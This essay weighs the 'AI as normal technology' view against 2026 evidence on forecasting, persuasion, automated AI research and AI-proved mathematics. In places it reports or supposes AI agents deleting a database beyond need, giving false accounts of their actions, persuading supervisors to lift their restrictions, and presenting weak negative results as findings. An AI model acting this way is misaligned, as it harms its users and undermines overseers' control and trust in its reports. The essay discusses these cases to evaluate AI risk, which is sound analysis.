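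Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary safeguards to control AI agents, such as narrow permissions, backups, monitoring and a reliable way to stop the agent. If an agent deletes a database and never needed permission to do so, the fairly obvious remedy is to withhold that permission, and the incident is weak evidence against their view. It would be much stronger evidence if agents repeatedly caused lasting harm at companies that had all these safeguards, and stronger still if the agents had also given false accounts of what they had done.

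## Whether AI outperforms people at forecasting and persuasion

Narrow permissions and backups will control an AI system only if it cannot far outthink the people who maintain those safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI could outthink people to that degree, and their original essay named two tasks that could test this view. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

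The essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion are its most concrete. They test the claim about the limits of AI's abilities more directly than jobs or productivity can, because researchers can compare an AI's forecasts with a person's without waiting for firms to reorganise.

### Why people might already be near the limit

Narayanan and Kapoor think human ability depends much more on knowledge and tools than on biology, and that few tasks benefit from sheer computation as much as chess does. They believe that in many other tasks, trained people are already close to the "irreducible error", which remains because outcomes are partly random.

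Scott Alexander, replying for the AI Futures Project, argued that people evolved on the African savanna, where nothing rewarded them for giving accurate probabilities, so there is no particular reason to think they reached the best possible accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their guide in AI as Normal Technology that nobody expects a time traveller from the savanna to predict elections, and that modern forecasters do well because they have polls, training and software. They added that the irreducible error isn't fixed, because better polls would reduce it. They claim that forecasting involves fairly simple calculations, so a trained team with simple tools can get almost all the accuracy that the available data allow.

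This deals with the argument from evolution, but it depends on an empirical claim about how much work a good forecast takes. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the professional forecaster de Neufville (2026) gives a reason to doubt that claim. He argues that people often use judgement because a full analysis would take too long. An AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one contest, a system from the forecasting company Preseen read election results in Amharic from files published by Ethiopia's election board. De Neufville works with Preseen, but he had argued the opposite a year earlier.

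If shortcuts like these cause much of people's error, forecasting is more like chess than Narayanan and Kapoor think. But their prediction is about teams, which matters because a large enough team with enough time could read the Ethiopian results too.

### The Brier score

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores mean more accurate forecasts.

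If a forecaster gives a candidate an 80% chance and the candidate wins, the score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If the candidate loses, the score is 0.8², or 0.64. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The Brier score also makes the idea of irreducible error precise. If an event has a real chance p and the forecaster says f, then

**expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²**

The first term is the irreducible error. For an event with a 70% chance, even a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average, while one who says 60% scores 0.22. An error of ten percentage points worsens the score by only 0.01, so if trained people are usually that close, a perfect AI would hardly beat them.

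But events that look random may only seem so because forecasters lack information. Half of the events that people put at 70% might really have a 95% chance, and the other half 45%. A forecaster who could tell which were which would score about 0.15 on average instead of 0.21. Much of the dispute about the ceiling is over how often better research could separate events this way.

### Metaculus contests: from a clear human lead to a tie

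Metaculus runs contests in which ten of its professional forecasters and ten of the best AI systems, or "bots", answer the same questions. It combines each group's answers into a team forecast. The figures below come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Contest | Professionals' lead, points per question | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
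| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 (May to August) | 0.26 | No |

The scale is logarithmic. A lead of 20 points means the professionals typically gave about 22% more probability to what happened, for example 61% where the bots gave 50%. A lead of 0.26 points corresponds to 50.1% instead of 50%.

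Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction looked safe when they published it in April 2025. It looked safer over the next few months, as the professionals' lead grew and Metaculus found no clear trend in the bots' favour over the first four contests. Later that year, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger contrasted two guesses about when AI would match top forecasters in *How well can large language models predict the future?* The economist Tyler Cowen's guess of one or two years has turned out much better than the statistician Nate Silver's guess of 10 to 15.

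Metaculus reported that in spring 2026 the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the 99 questions both groups answered, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot that spring, but by the summer only four did.

The summer tie is less precise than a gap of 0.26 suggests. Wilson's p-value of 0.935 implies an uncertainty of about six points in either direction, so either team might be several points better. Using more bots didn't help, since a team of all 274 finished 12 points behind the professionals.

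The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest in which people and machines compete individually on about 50 questions a season. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026, and Preseen's system came third. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post by Alexander, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a bot winning the summer Cup at 15%. A bot won it in September, and Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that no AI had won the Cup before.

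This result got more attention than the comparison of teams, but it is weaker evidence. With so many entrants and so few questions, the winner needs luck as well as skill. Partway through the summer, only two of the humans from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. De Neufville, whose own company's systems were doing well, compared such results to exhibition matches. The Cup also provides no evidence about teams, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be harder to beat. The next Cup ends on 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

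### ForecastBench and the problem of copied prices

A second source of evidence is ForecastBench, a continuously updated test that compares AI with "superforecasters", the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Tetlock is president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

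ForecastBench converts Brier scores, after adjusting for how hard the questions were, into an index:

**index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100**

*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports forecasting scores on a scale where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores 50. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models with no special tuning a little over 61. Harford points out that all of them are closer to guessing than to perfection. Forecasts could have a lot of room to improve, or most of the remaining error could be irreducible.

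The comparison is unfair in several ways, some of which favour AI and others the superforecasters. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, on different questions from the ones AI systems answer now, so the result depends on the adjustment for difficulty. According to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, they also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but a large randomised trial supports its point about working alone, since teams in the trial beat individuals. In the superforecasters' favour, a reader of an earlier post by the Forecasting Research Institute objected that ForecastBench compares a single AI with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one member.

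Good Judgment's more serious objection is that AI systems may look skilled by copying existing forecasts, without doing any forecasting themselves. About half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and forecasters see the current market price or crowd forecast with each of these questions. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen.

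The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that a system would score 70.9 on these market questions if it submitted the price it had been shown.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
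| Best AI system, from the company Cassi | 76.6 |

The objection is correct for ordinary models, because nearly all their apparent skill comes from the price, and they would do better if they copied it exactly. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 did significantly worse than the price. The objection is much weaker against Cassi's system, which improved on the price by slightly more than the superforecasters did. The superforecasters had also seen the price, and some mentioned it in their reasoning. Neither lead over the price is secure, because Dominus found no forecaster, human or machine, that had demonstrably beaten the price after a correction for the number of tests.

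Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did no worse than the market but relied heavily on it. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters gave it a 100% chance, while the market-implied probability was in the low 90s. The superforecasters' advantage was small. If the market was at 92%, its Brier score on that question was 0.0064 and theirs was zero. A forecast of 100% also scores very badly when it is wrong, which one correct forecast can't show.

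Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, found that a start-up's AI system beat analysts' estimates of company earnings 40 times out of 50. However, companies usually report earnings a little above the analysts' consensus, so always guessing slightly above it might also win most of the time. Forecasting earnings is also a different task from forecasting geopolitical events.

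### What would refute the forecasting prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction implies a tie at this stage. If trained people are already near the irreducible error, improving AI should catch up with them and then stop. But a tie would also occur for a while if AI were on its way to a large lead. In his July post, Alexander called the prediction "a great test case" for this reason. He thought forecasters would have a good idea of the answer within a year, and that it should be decisive within two.

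A 20-point gap had almost closed by the next contest, and change that fast is some reason to doubt the prediction. But the bots' further gain between spring and summer 2026 was too small to distinguish from chance, and two contests are too few to show whether progress has stopped.

Metaculus's questions are also much broader than the prediction, covering sport, health and business, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. In July, Alexander guessed that bots were very slightly better in finance and humans very slightly better at everything else. If so, an overall tie could hide a human lead in geopolitics. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares AI forecasts with those of experts and the Metaculus community, but it has expert forecasts for only six events.

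The phrase about tools needs a rule as well. If the human team can consult the AI system it is competing against, it can copy the answers and is unlikely to lose by much, so the prediction could hardly fail. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote of "simple automated tools", which suggests search engines, spreadsheets and statistical models. Here is a question that would test the prediction on that reading:

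*In both 2027 and 2028, will a team of ten AI systems, chosen in advance, beat a team of ten professional forecasters by at least five Metaculus points per question, on at least 200 geopolitical questions a year, with a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero?*

The professionals should be allowed to discuss the questions and update their answers, but not to see AI forecasts. Five points is the difference in score between giving the actual outcome a 52.6% chance and giving it a 50% chance. A much smaller lead would hardly be meaningful, and it could easily go undetected in contests the size of the recent ones. If the lead held for two years in a row, luck would be a poor explanation.

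A second test would compare the forecasts of an AI system working alone with those of the same system when professionals can overrule it. If the professionals improved the forecasts, people would still be contributing something, even if AI could beat them when they worked without it. If they made no difference or made the forecasts worse, that would be some evidence against the belief that people with AI tools can keep up with AI.

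These contests also leave out some uses of forecasts, such as estimating how a policy would change the chance of some event, which governments often want to know. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions of this kind in about late 2025, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The specialists Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions. People and AI can also make the same mistake. In summer 2026, top forecasters of both kinds gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, which it has since done.

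AI can make forecasting cheaper and faster without being more accurate than people. Alexander got a forecast from the company FutureSearch in five minutes for $8, while a human team might take weeks and charge thousands of dollars. One founder told him that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Even if this is true, it doesn't show that the system was more accurate than the best people on any given question, because the system could search far more markets for mispriced bets than a person could. Cheap forecasts of human quality might change how firms and governments make decisions without contradicting Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

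### How much room is left above human level

In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (August 2026), Alexander tried to estimate the limit of forecasting accuracy. He was responding to Daniel Reeves, who thinks people may already be close to it. A 2010 study Reeves co-wrote found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% for sports results and 6% for film takings.

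Alexander replied that sport is a bad guide because leagues deliberately keep it unpredictable, for instance by capping what teams can spend on players. In the sports data, the markets' Brier score was only 0.04 better than answering 50% every time, while Metaculus's professionals beat that baseline by 0.13. This seems a good reason not to apply the sports figures directly to geopolitics, but it shows only that geopolitics is more predictable than sport. The professionals may already be predicting most of what can be predicted.

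He made his own estimates on a scale where an average person scores 0 and a perfect forecaster 100. He put the best AI system at 30, professional forecasters at 35, and Samotsvety, a team with an exceptional record, between 40 and 50. He then made three guesses about how far AI could go, each based on the size of an earlier advance. To illustrate them, he imagined a market that gives 50% to an event that later happens, and estimated the probability the best possible AI would have given. The last column converts his answers into approximate Metaculus points.

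| If the gain from AI resembles | AI's maximum score | AI's forecast when the market says 50% | Lead over the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| The step from simple models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% | 8 points |
| Samotsvety's lead over other professionals | 65 | 56% | 11 points |
| The lead of chess programs over grandmasters | 85 | 62% | 22 points |

The largest of these leads is about the size of the professionals' lead over the bots in mid-2025, which was not trivial. Even the smallest is larger than the uncertainty in either of the 2026 team contests, so the contests should be able to detect an AI lead of any of these sizes on geopolitical questions.

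The estimates are fragile. They rest on the unsupported assumption that the next advance will be about as large as some earlier one, so none of them measures a limit. The second and third also depend heavily on Samotsvety's score. The figure of 65 comes from putting Samotsvety at 50, which is 15 points above the professionals, and adding another 15. But the 50 comes from Samotsvety's own account of its record, and a reviewer told Alexander that 40 was more realistic. With 40, the same method gives 45, which is within the range Alexander allows for Samotsvety today. The chess estimate would shrink too, because it uses three times the same lead.

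Alexander is open about most of this. He guessed some points on the scale, used AI to help with the arithmetic, and treated geopolitical events as equally hard to predict, although some are nearly random and others would be easy to predict for someone who understood them well enough. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond top humans. His estimates show what a large lead would look like, but they provide little evidence that AI will gain one.

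### Persuasion: changing opinions

The second prediction matters most for control. If an AI system could persuade people to act against their own interests, it might also persuade its supervisors to remove its restrictions. Researchers have run large randomised experiments on AI persuasion, but most measure opinions rather than actions.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 Americans debated a topic online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than with a human opponent. Without them, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than a person.

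The effects on voters have been smaller than that figure might suggest. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for a candidate before national elections. In the United States, a conversation with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. A 4-point shift is much larger than a typical political advertisement produces, but a voter who moves from 20 to 24 will almost certainly vote the same way.

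The largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Both had a larger effect than tailoring the message to the person. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This suggests that developers could make persuasive AI quite easily, but the study had no human persuaders, so it can't show whether AI is more persuasive than people.

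No participant in these experiments was asked to give anything up. Someone who comes to favour a different tax policy, or even a different candidate, hasn't acted against their own interest.

### Persuasion: acting against one's interest

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi et al., 2025) tested persuasion on people who had money at stake. Participants took an online quiz that paid them for correct answers while they chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus. The persuader argued for a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. Participants chose that answer 67.5% of the time when Claude argued for it and 59.9% of the time when a person did. When the persuader argued for wrong answers, accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points with Claude and 8 with humans, so the people who talked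 to Claude earned less.

Whether this counts against Narayanan and Kapoor depends on what they mean by acting against self-interest. The participants were trying to earn as much as they could but were mistaken about how to do it. Fraud victims are usually in the same position, so excluding such cases altogether would be odd. But persuading someone to believe a false answer to a trivia question is very different from persuading an engineer to switch off a safeguard that the engineer knows is important.

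The human persuaders were also ordinary participants, while the prediction is about trained persuaders. An experienced salesperson might have done much better. But GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are now far behind the best models, so newer systems might have a larger lead. The quiz is some evidence against the prediction, and the same result against professionals would be considerably stronger evidence.

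A better experiment could make the cost obvious without exposing anyone to real harm. Each participant would receive a guaranteed fee and a $10 bonus, then choose whether to keep the whole bonus or return $6 of it to the researchers. The screen would show both options throughout. Either an AI system or a trained salesperson with simple tools would spend ten minutes trying to talk the participant into returning the money, while a control group would choose without talking to anyone. All participants would consent in advance to the possibility that the persuader might lie.

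Participants who give up the $6 should return it to the researchers, because giving it to charity would be generous, not irrational. The researchers should not tell participants about the persuader's pay, because some would then give up the money as a favour to a person but not to a machine. The warning about lies would make everyone harder to persuade, but it would apply equally to both kinds of persuader. If salespeople succeeded with 10% of participants and AI with 15%, the researchers would need nearly 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

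The researchers could also run a version that hides the options' values, so that the persuader can mislead people about them. If AI did much better than salespeople only in that version, its advantage would come from deception, and people could defend themselves by checking its claims independently. If it also did much better when participants could see exactly what they were giving up, checking facts would not be enough to protect them, and the result would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

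## Whether AI can take over AI research and make discoveries

AI forecasts about as well as professional forecasters, but that parity would soon stop mattering if AI could improve itself until it was far ahead. This process, called recursive self-improvement, drives the period of rapid progress in *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if a company achieves it, but they still don't expect it to bring superintelligence.

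### What would follow from self-improvement

Their reason is that the bottlenecks lie outside the laboratory. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan gave the example of curing cancer, which people expect a superintelligence to do. The hard part of developing a treatment is the clinical trials, which often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years, and an AI system that redesigned itself overnight would still have to wait for the results.

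This argument is convincing about cures but less so about superintelligence, because a system that had to wait for trials might still be far more intelligent than people. Better research could also increase the share of drugs that pass their trials. Suppose one drug in ten passes now, and AI raises that to one in two. The trials would take as long as before, but testing the same number of drugs would yield five times as many treatments.

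AI 2027 argues that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence because AI research needs little from outside the company. Researchers write code, run experiments on computers and study the results, without waiting for patients or customers. In Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor expect a lack of real-world data to hold progress back. If AI can't learn what it needs to know about medicine or politics without long experience of them, self-improvement might produce an AI that is brilliant at AI research but ordinary at everything else.

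Narayanan thinks people confuse four kinds of progress. He compares these people to explorers approaching Hawaii, who can use one name for all the islands from a distance but need a name for each as they get closer.

| Kind of progress | Meaning | What Narayanan expects |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | An AI system builds its own successor | Achievable in a laboratory, but would mostly improve things that are easy to check, such as speed and efficiency |
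| Humanlike AI | AI matches people across a range of mental abilities, including creativity | Still a very long way off |
| Economically transformative AI | AI can do a wide range of valuable work | Today's models could achieve it over a couple of decades |
| Superintelligence | AI far surpasses people | Many tasks have limits that people have nearly reached, and people with AI can keep up on the rest |

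He says that none of these implies any of the others, so a company that announced the first would not have shown that it had the rest. That rule is useful for reading announcements, but one of these can still make another more likely, and Narayanan and Kapoor treat self-improvement that way in their own concession.

Kapoor and Narayanan also expect bottlenecks within AI research itself. Their *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) argues that if many bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speed-up in the parts AI can do would give only a small speed-up overall. The size of the overall speed-up depends on how much of the research AI can do. By the bottleneck formula used earlier for jobs, making half of AI research a hundred times faster would not quite double its pace, but making 90% of it that much faster would raise the pace about ninefold.

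### Shadow evaluations: two papers that AI agents tried to write

Most tests of AI as a researcher have it improve a number that a program measures, such as how fast a small model trains. Agents have beaten human experts on several of these tests. In the summer of 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues) tried to test the parts of research that no program can score.

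Researchers found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. Each team wrote out its paper's main question without hinting at promising approaches. An AI agent then tried to answer the question and write its own paper, which the team reviewed as it would a conference submission. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same problem.

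One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data fed to a model that analyses tables has shifted from what the model expects. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and more credit for experiments on rented processors. It could use the open web, start helper agents and send its drafts to AI reviewers.

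The original authors rejected both papers. The personas paper scored 2 and the paper on tables scored 1, on a scale from 1 to 6. One reviewer called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The other reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. Before the test, nine out of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Both reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and much like their own.

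The agents tested those ideas on small sets of artificial or hand-picked data, gave up quickly when the ideas ran into trouble, and then presented the weak negative results as findings. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a really different one, though it had more than 100 hours left.

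Feedback didn't help much. In about fifteen rounds of review, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also lost track of their resources and instructions. Both agents spent less than half their model budget, and both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

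Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex program. This agent found a real dataset, which was an improvement, but it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days and again produced nothing new.

After two failures in two attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 78% by the usual 95% standard. The details are stronger evidence than the count, because neither paper came close and the same mistakes appeared in every run. But the test had no human comparison, so we don't know how well a good researcher new to the question would have done in six days. The original papers were also only submissions. The reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work, and they may have preferred their own approach.

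The core team, which includes Narayanan and Kapoor, acknowledges that it is known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. It recruited collaborators who disagreed and published most of its records. Both steps are good but incomplete safeguards against bias.

A more serious limitation, as of December 2026, is that both companies have released stronger models than the ones tested. The researchers also couldn't test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best model at the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do frontier AI research. Outsiders may therefore be testing models that are weaker at AI research than the ones AI companies use themselves.

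The result does little to help decide between the two views. The AI Futures Project's forecasters don't expect even an Automated Coder until 2028 or later, so they too would have expected agents to lack research judgement in mid-2026. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on newer models, and how fast the scores rise will be more informative.

### AI's share of the work at Anthropic

Anthropic's figures make AI research look much closer to automation. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. By September the share had passed 90%, according to Infobae's October 2026 report on a securities filing. According to the same filing, daily code per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 level.

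These figures are evidence that something other than code limits research. If code were the limit, a 45-fold increase in it should have made Anthropic's models improve many times faster, and nothing suggests that they have.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tries to measure more directly how much of the company's research and development AI does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology report, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on Epoch AI's six-level scale, from no AI to full autonomy.

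By August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant that it did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it.

Anthropic made this estimate itself, using its own models' ratings of its own models. The estimate also measures AI's share of the work, which can differ a good deal from its share of the progress. If AI makes some kinds of experiment easier to run, the company will run more of them, and AI's share will rise even if people still make every decision that matters. And if the work that Claude led had taken no human time, with everything else unchanged, the company's output would have risen by at most 35% (1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35). Still, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, and is the kind of change that should come first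 if *AI 2027* is right. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data so they can monitor these figures, which would make later ones more credible.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures results instead of effort by merging many benchmarks into one scale. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, it reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record. At the old rate, that gain would take a little over four months.

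Epoch AI found that the new score beat the earlier trend, but a single model can do that for many reasons, including a larger training run. Self-improvement should make the index rise faster and faster over several years, but growing spending on computing power could have the same effect. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to improve quickly on benchmarks even without self-improvement, because benchmarks are easy to check.

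| Measure | Latest figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow evaluations | 2 and 1 out of 6 | Whether an agent can do a whole open-ended project | Narrow work that may matter more to AI companies |
| Share of code written by Claude | Over 90% | Who types the code | Who decides what to build |
| Share of research led by Claude | 26% | How much work AI does under supervision | How much that work contributes to progress |
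| Epoch Capabilities Index | 174 | How well models do on benchmarks | Why they improved, and anything benchmarks can't test |

An agent that fails at open-ended research can still lead a quarter of a company's work if that quarter is mostly engineering and well-defined experiments. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the progress in leading models depends on open-ended research.

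### The mathematics of autumn 2026

In his keynote, Narayanan argued that creativity was a barrier to humanlike AI. He said that great scientific inventions often involve a connection between fields that seem unrelated, and that language models "seem to be nowhere close to that". He allowed for a few exceptions in narrow domains, such as the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He also described his explanations as hypotheses that needed testing.

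One test came on 18 October 2026, when OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), included a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before.

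In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about how much work it takes to multiply two large matrices, or grids of numbers. The method taught in schools takes eight times as much work when the matrices double in size. Decades of research had brought this down to about 5.2 times, and many researchers expected the limit to be 4. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) explains that the limit is instead about 4.8, because the work grows as the size to the power 9/4. The result may not help AI improve itself, even though AI models spend most of their computing power on matrix multiplication. It concerns very large matrices, and a method that is faster for those can be slower at every size that anyone uses.

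The most famous result was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from a standard estimate. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that separately written programs confirmed that every step was valid and that the theorem proved was the Riemann hypothesis.

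This proof is the best test of Narayanan's claim because the mathematician Terence Tao had said in advance what it would take. In March, he said that solving the problem would surely require either a new type of mathematics or a connection between two previously unconnected areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of such a connection. Mathematicians long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One proof, by Stepanov, uses functions that vanish many times over at the same point. Counting those repetitions involves something like taking a derivative, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Claude suggested imitating the repetitions with a chain of "theta lifts", operations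 from a different part of number theory. For primes up to a million, the chain would have about a thousand lifts. Alpöge thought this idea alone would astonish other mathematicians.

It is hard to reconcile that with "nowhere close". Narayanan could reply that the human made the first connection. Alpöge says that he had Claude work with him on combining "two quite different ideas" in a simpler setting, and that he found the right place to apply them. But by his account, Claude then made several leaps he had not foreseen, in one of the deepest parts of mathematics.

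### How independent the work was

In November 2025, both sides agreed in Asterisk that AI would probably still not be able to "independently discover new science" in early 2029. Whether this prediction has already failed depends on what two words mean.

If "independently" means without human help at any stage, the Riemann proof doesn't count. Alpöge steered the search, and the timeline in his letter starts with a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. Earlier in 2026, someone at Anthropic asked Claude to prove the hypothesis and it failed, although Anthropic reports that the attempt produced a smaller new result about the same function. The failure suggests that Alpöge's guidance mattered, but the earlier attempt also lacked the October result, and Claude may have improved since then.

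OpenAI's proofs are better candidates. By September, the mathematician Daniel Litt had written that AI systems were "autonomously resolving major open questions." His *A beginning for mathematics* (2026) assumes that they will soon be better than people at most or all aspects of mathematics. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) is more cautious, and says that people still set the agenda, supply the first strategies and have to interpret the results.

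Human scientists get credit for a discovery even when someone else posed the question, so it seems fair to judge AI the same way. By that standard, the joint prediction has failed for mathematics more than two years early.

But "science" may not include mathematics, and the prediction has not clearly failed for subjects that depend on experiments. VentureBeat lists a candidate theory of quantum gravity among the things AI systems helped produce in November, but physicists can't confirm a theory like that by running a proof checker.

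The results are also hard to understand. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of code. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but can't yet say much about why.

### Whether skill at proofs carries over to other research

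Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He says this includes making AI better at making AI. Williams describes another possibility, in which AI solves the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggles to plan a wedding.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because software can check a proof quickly and reject an invalid one, however persuasive it sounds. A developer can let a model make millions of attempts and train it on the ones that pass. Some AI research has results that can be checked in a similar way, such as how quickly a model trains. But methods that help small models don't always help large ones, and testing an idea on a large model can cost millions of dollars, so developers may not be able to run such tests often.

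For open-ended research, developers would need a way to judge quality as reliably as Lean checks proofs. Kirgis and colleagues found a hint that AI could provide this, because AI reviewers spotted many of the faults that the agents couldn't fix. If AI is better at judging research than at doing it, developers could use its judgements as a training signal. The evidence is thin, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Giving the same reviewers the original human papers would be an easy way to test whether they can tell good papers from bad ones.

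AI has also found faults in at least one human-written proof that no program had checked. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, readers using several AI models reported problems in it within hours.

Even in mathematics, proofs are only part of the work. The pseudonymous blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, finds that AI can often do in minutes what used to take hours, but estimates a productivity gain of only about 50%. Thinking of theorems and making the results clear still take time. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, objects that asking what will happen to mathematics turns mathematicians into spectators, and would rather they asked what they *want* to happen. That would keep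 people in charge of where the subject goes, much as Narayanan hopes they will steer AI research. But if people keep that role because they want it, this isn't evidence that AI would choose problems badly.

### Which view the proofs count against

Narayanan's main distinction, between tasks that are easy to check and tasks that aren't, still holds, since the proofs came in the field where checking is easiest. His use of creativity as "the epitome of an unverifiable task" has held up less well. Nobody can score a creative idea directly, but a checker can score the proof it leads to, and a model trained to produce valid proofs may learn to produce such ideas.

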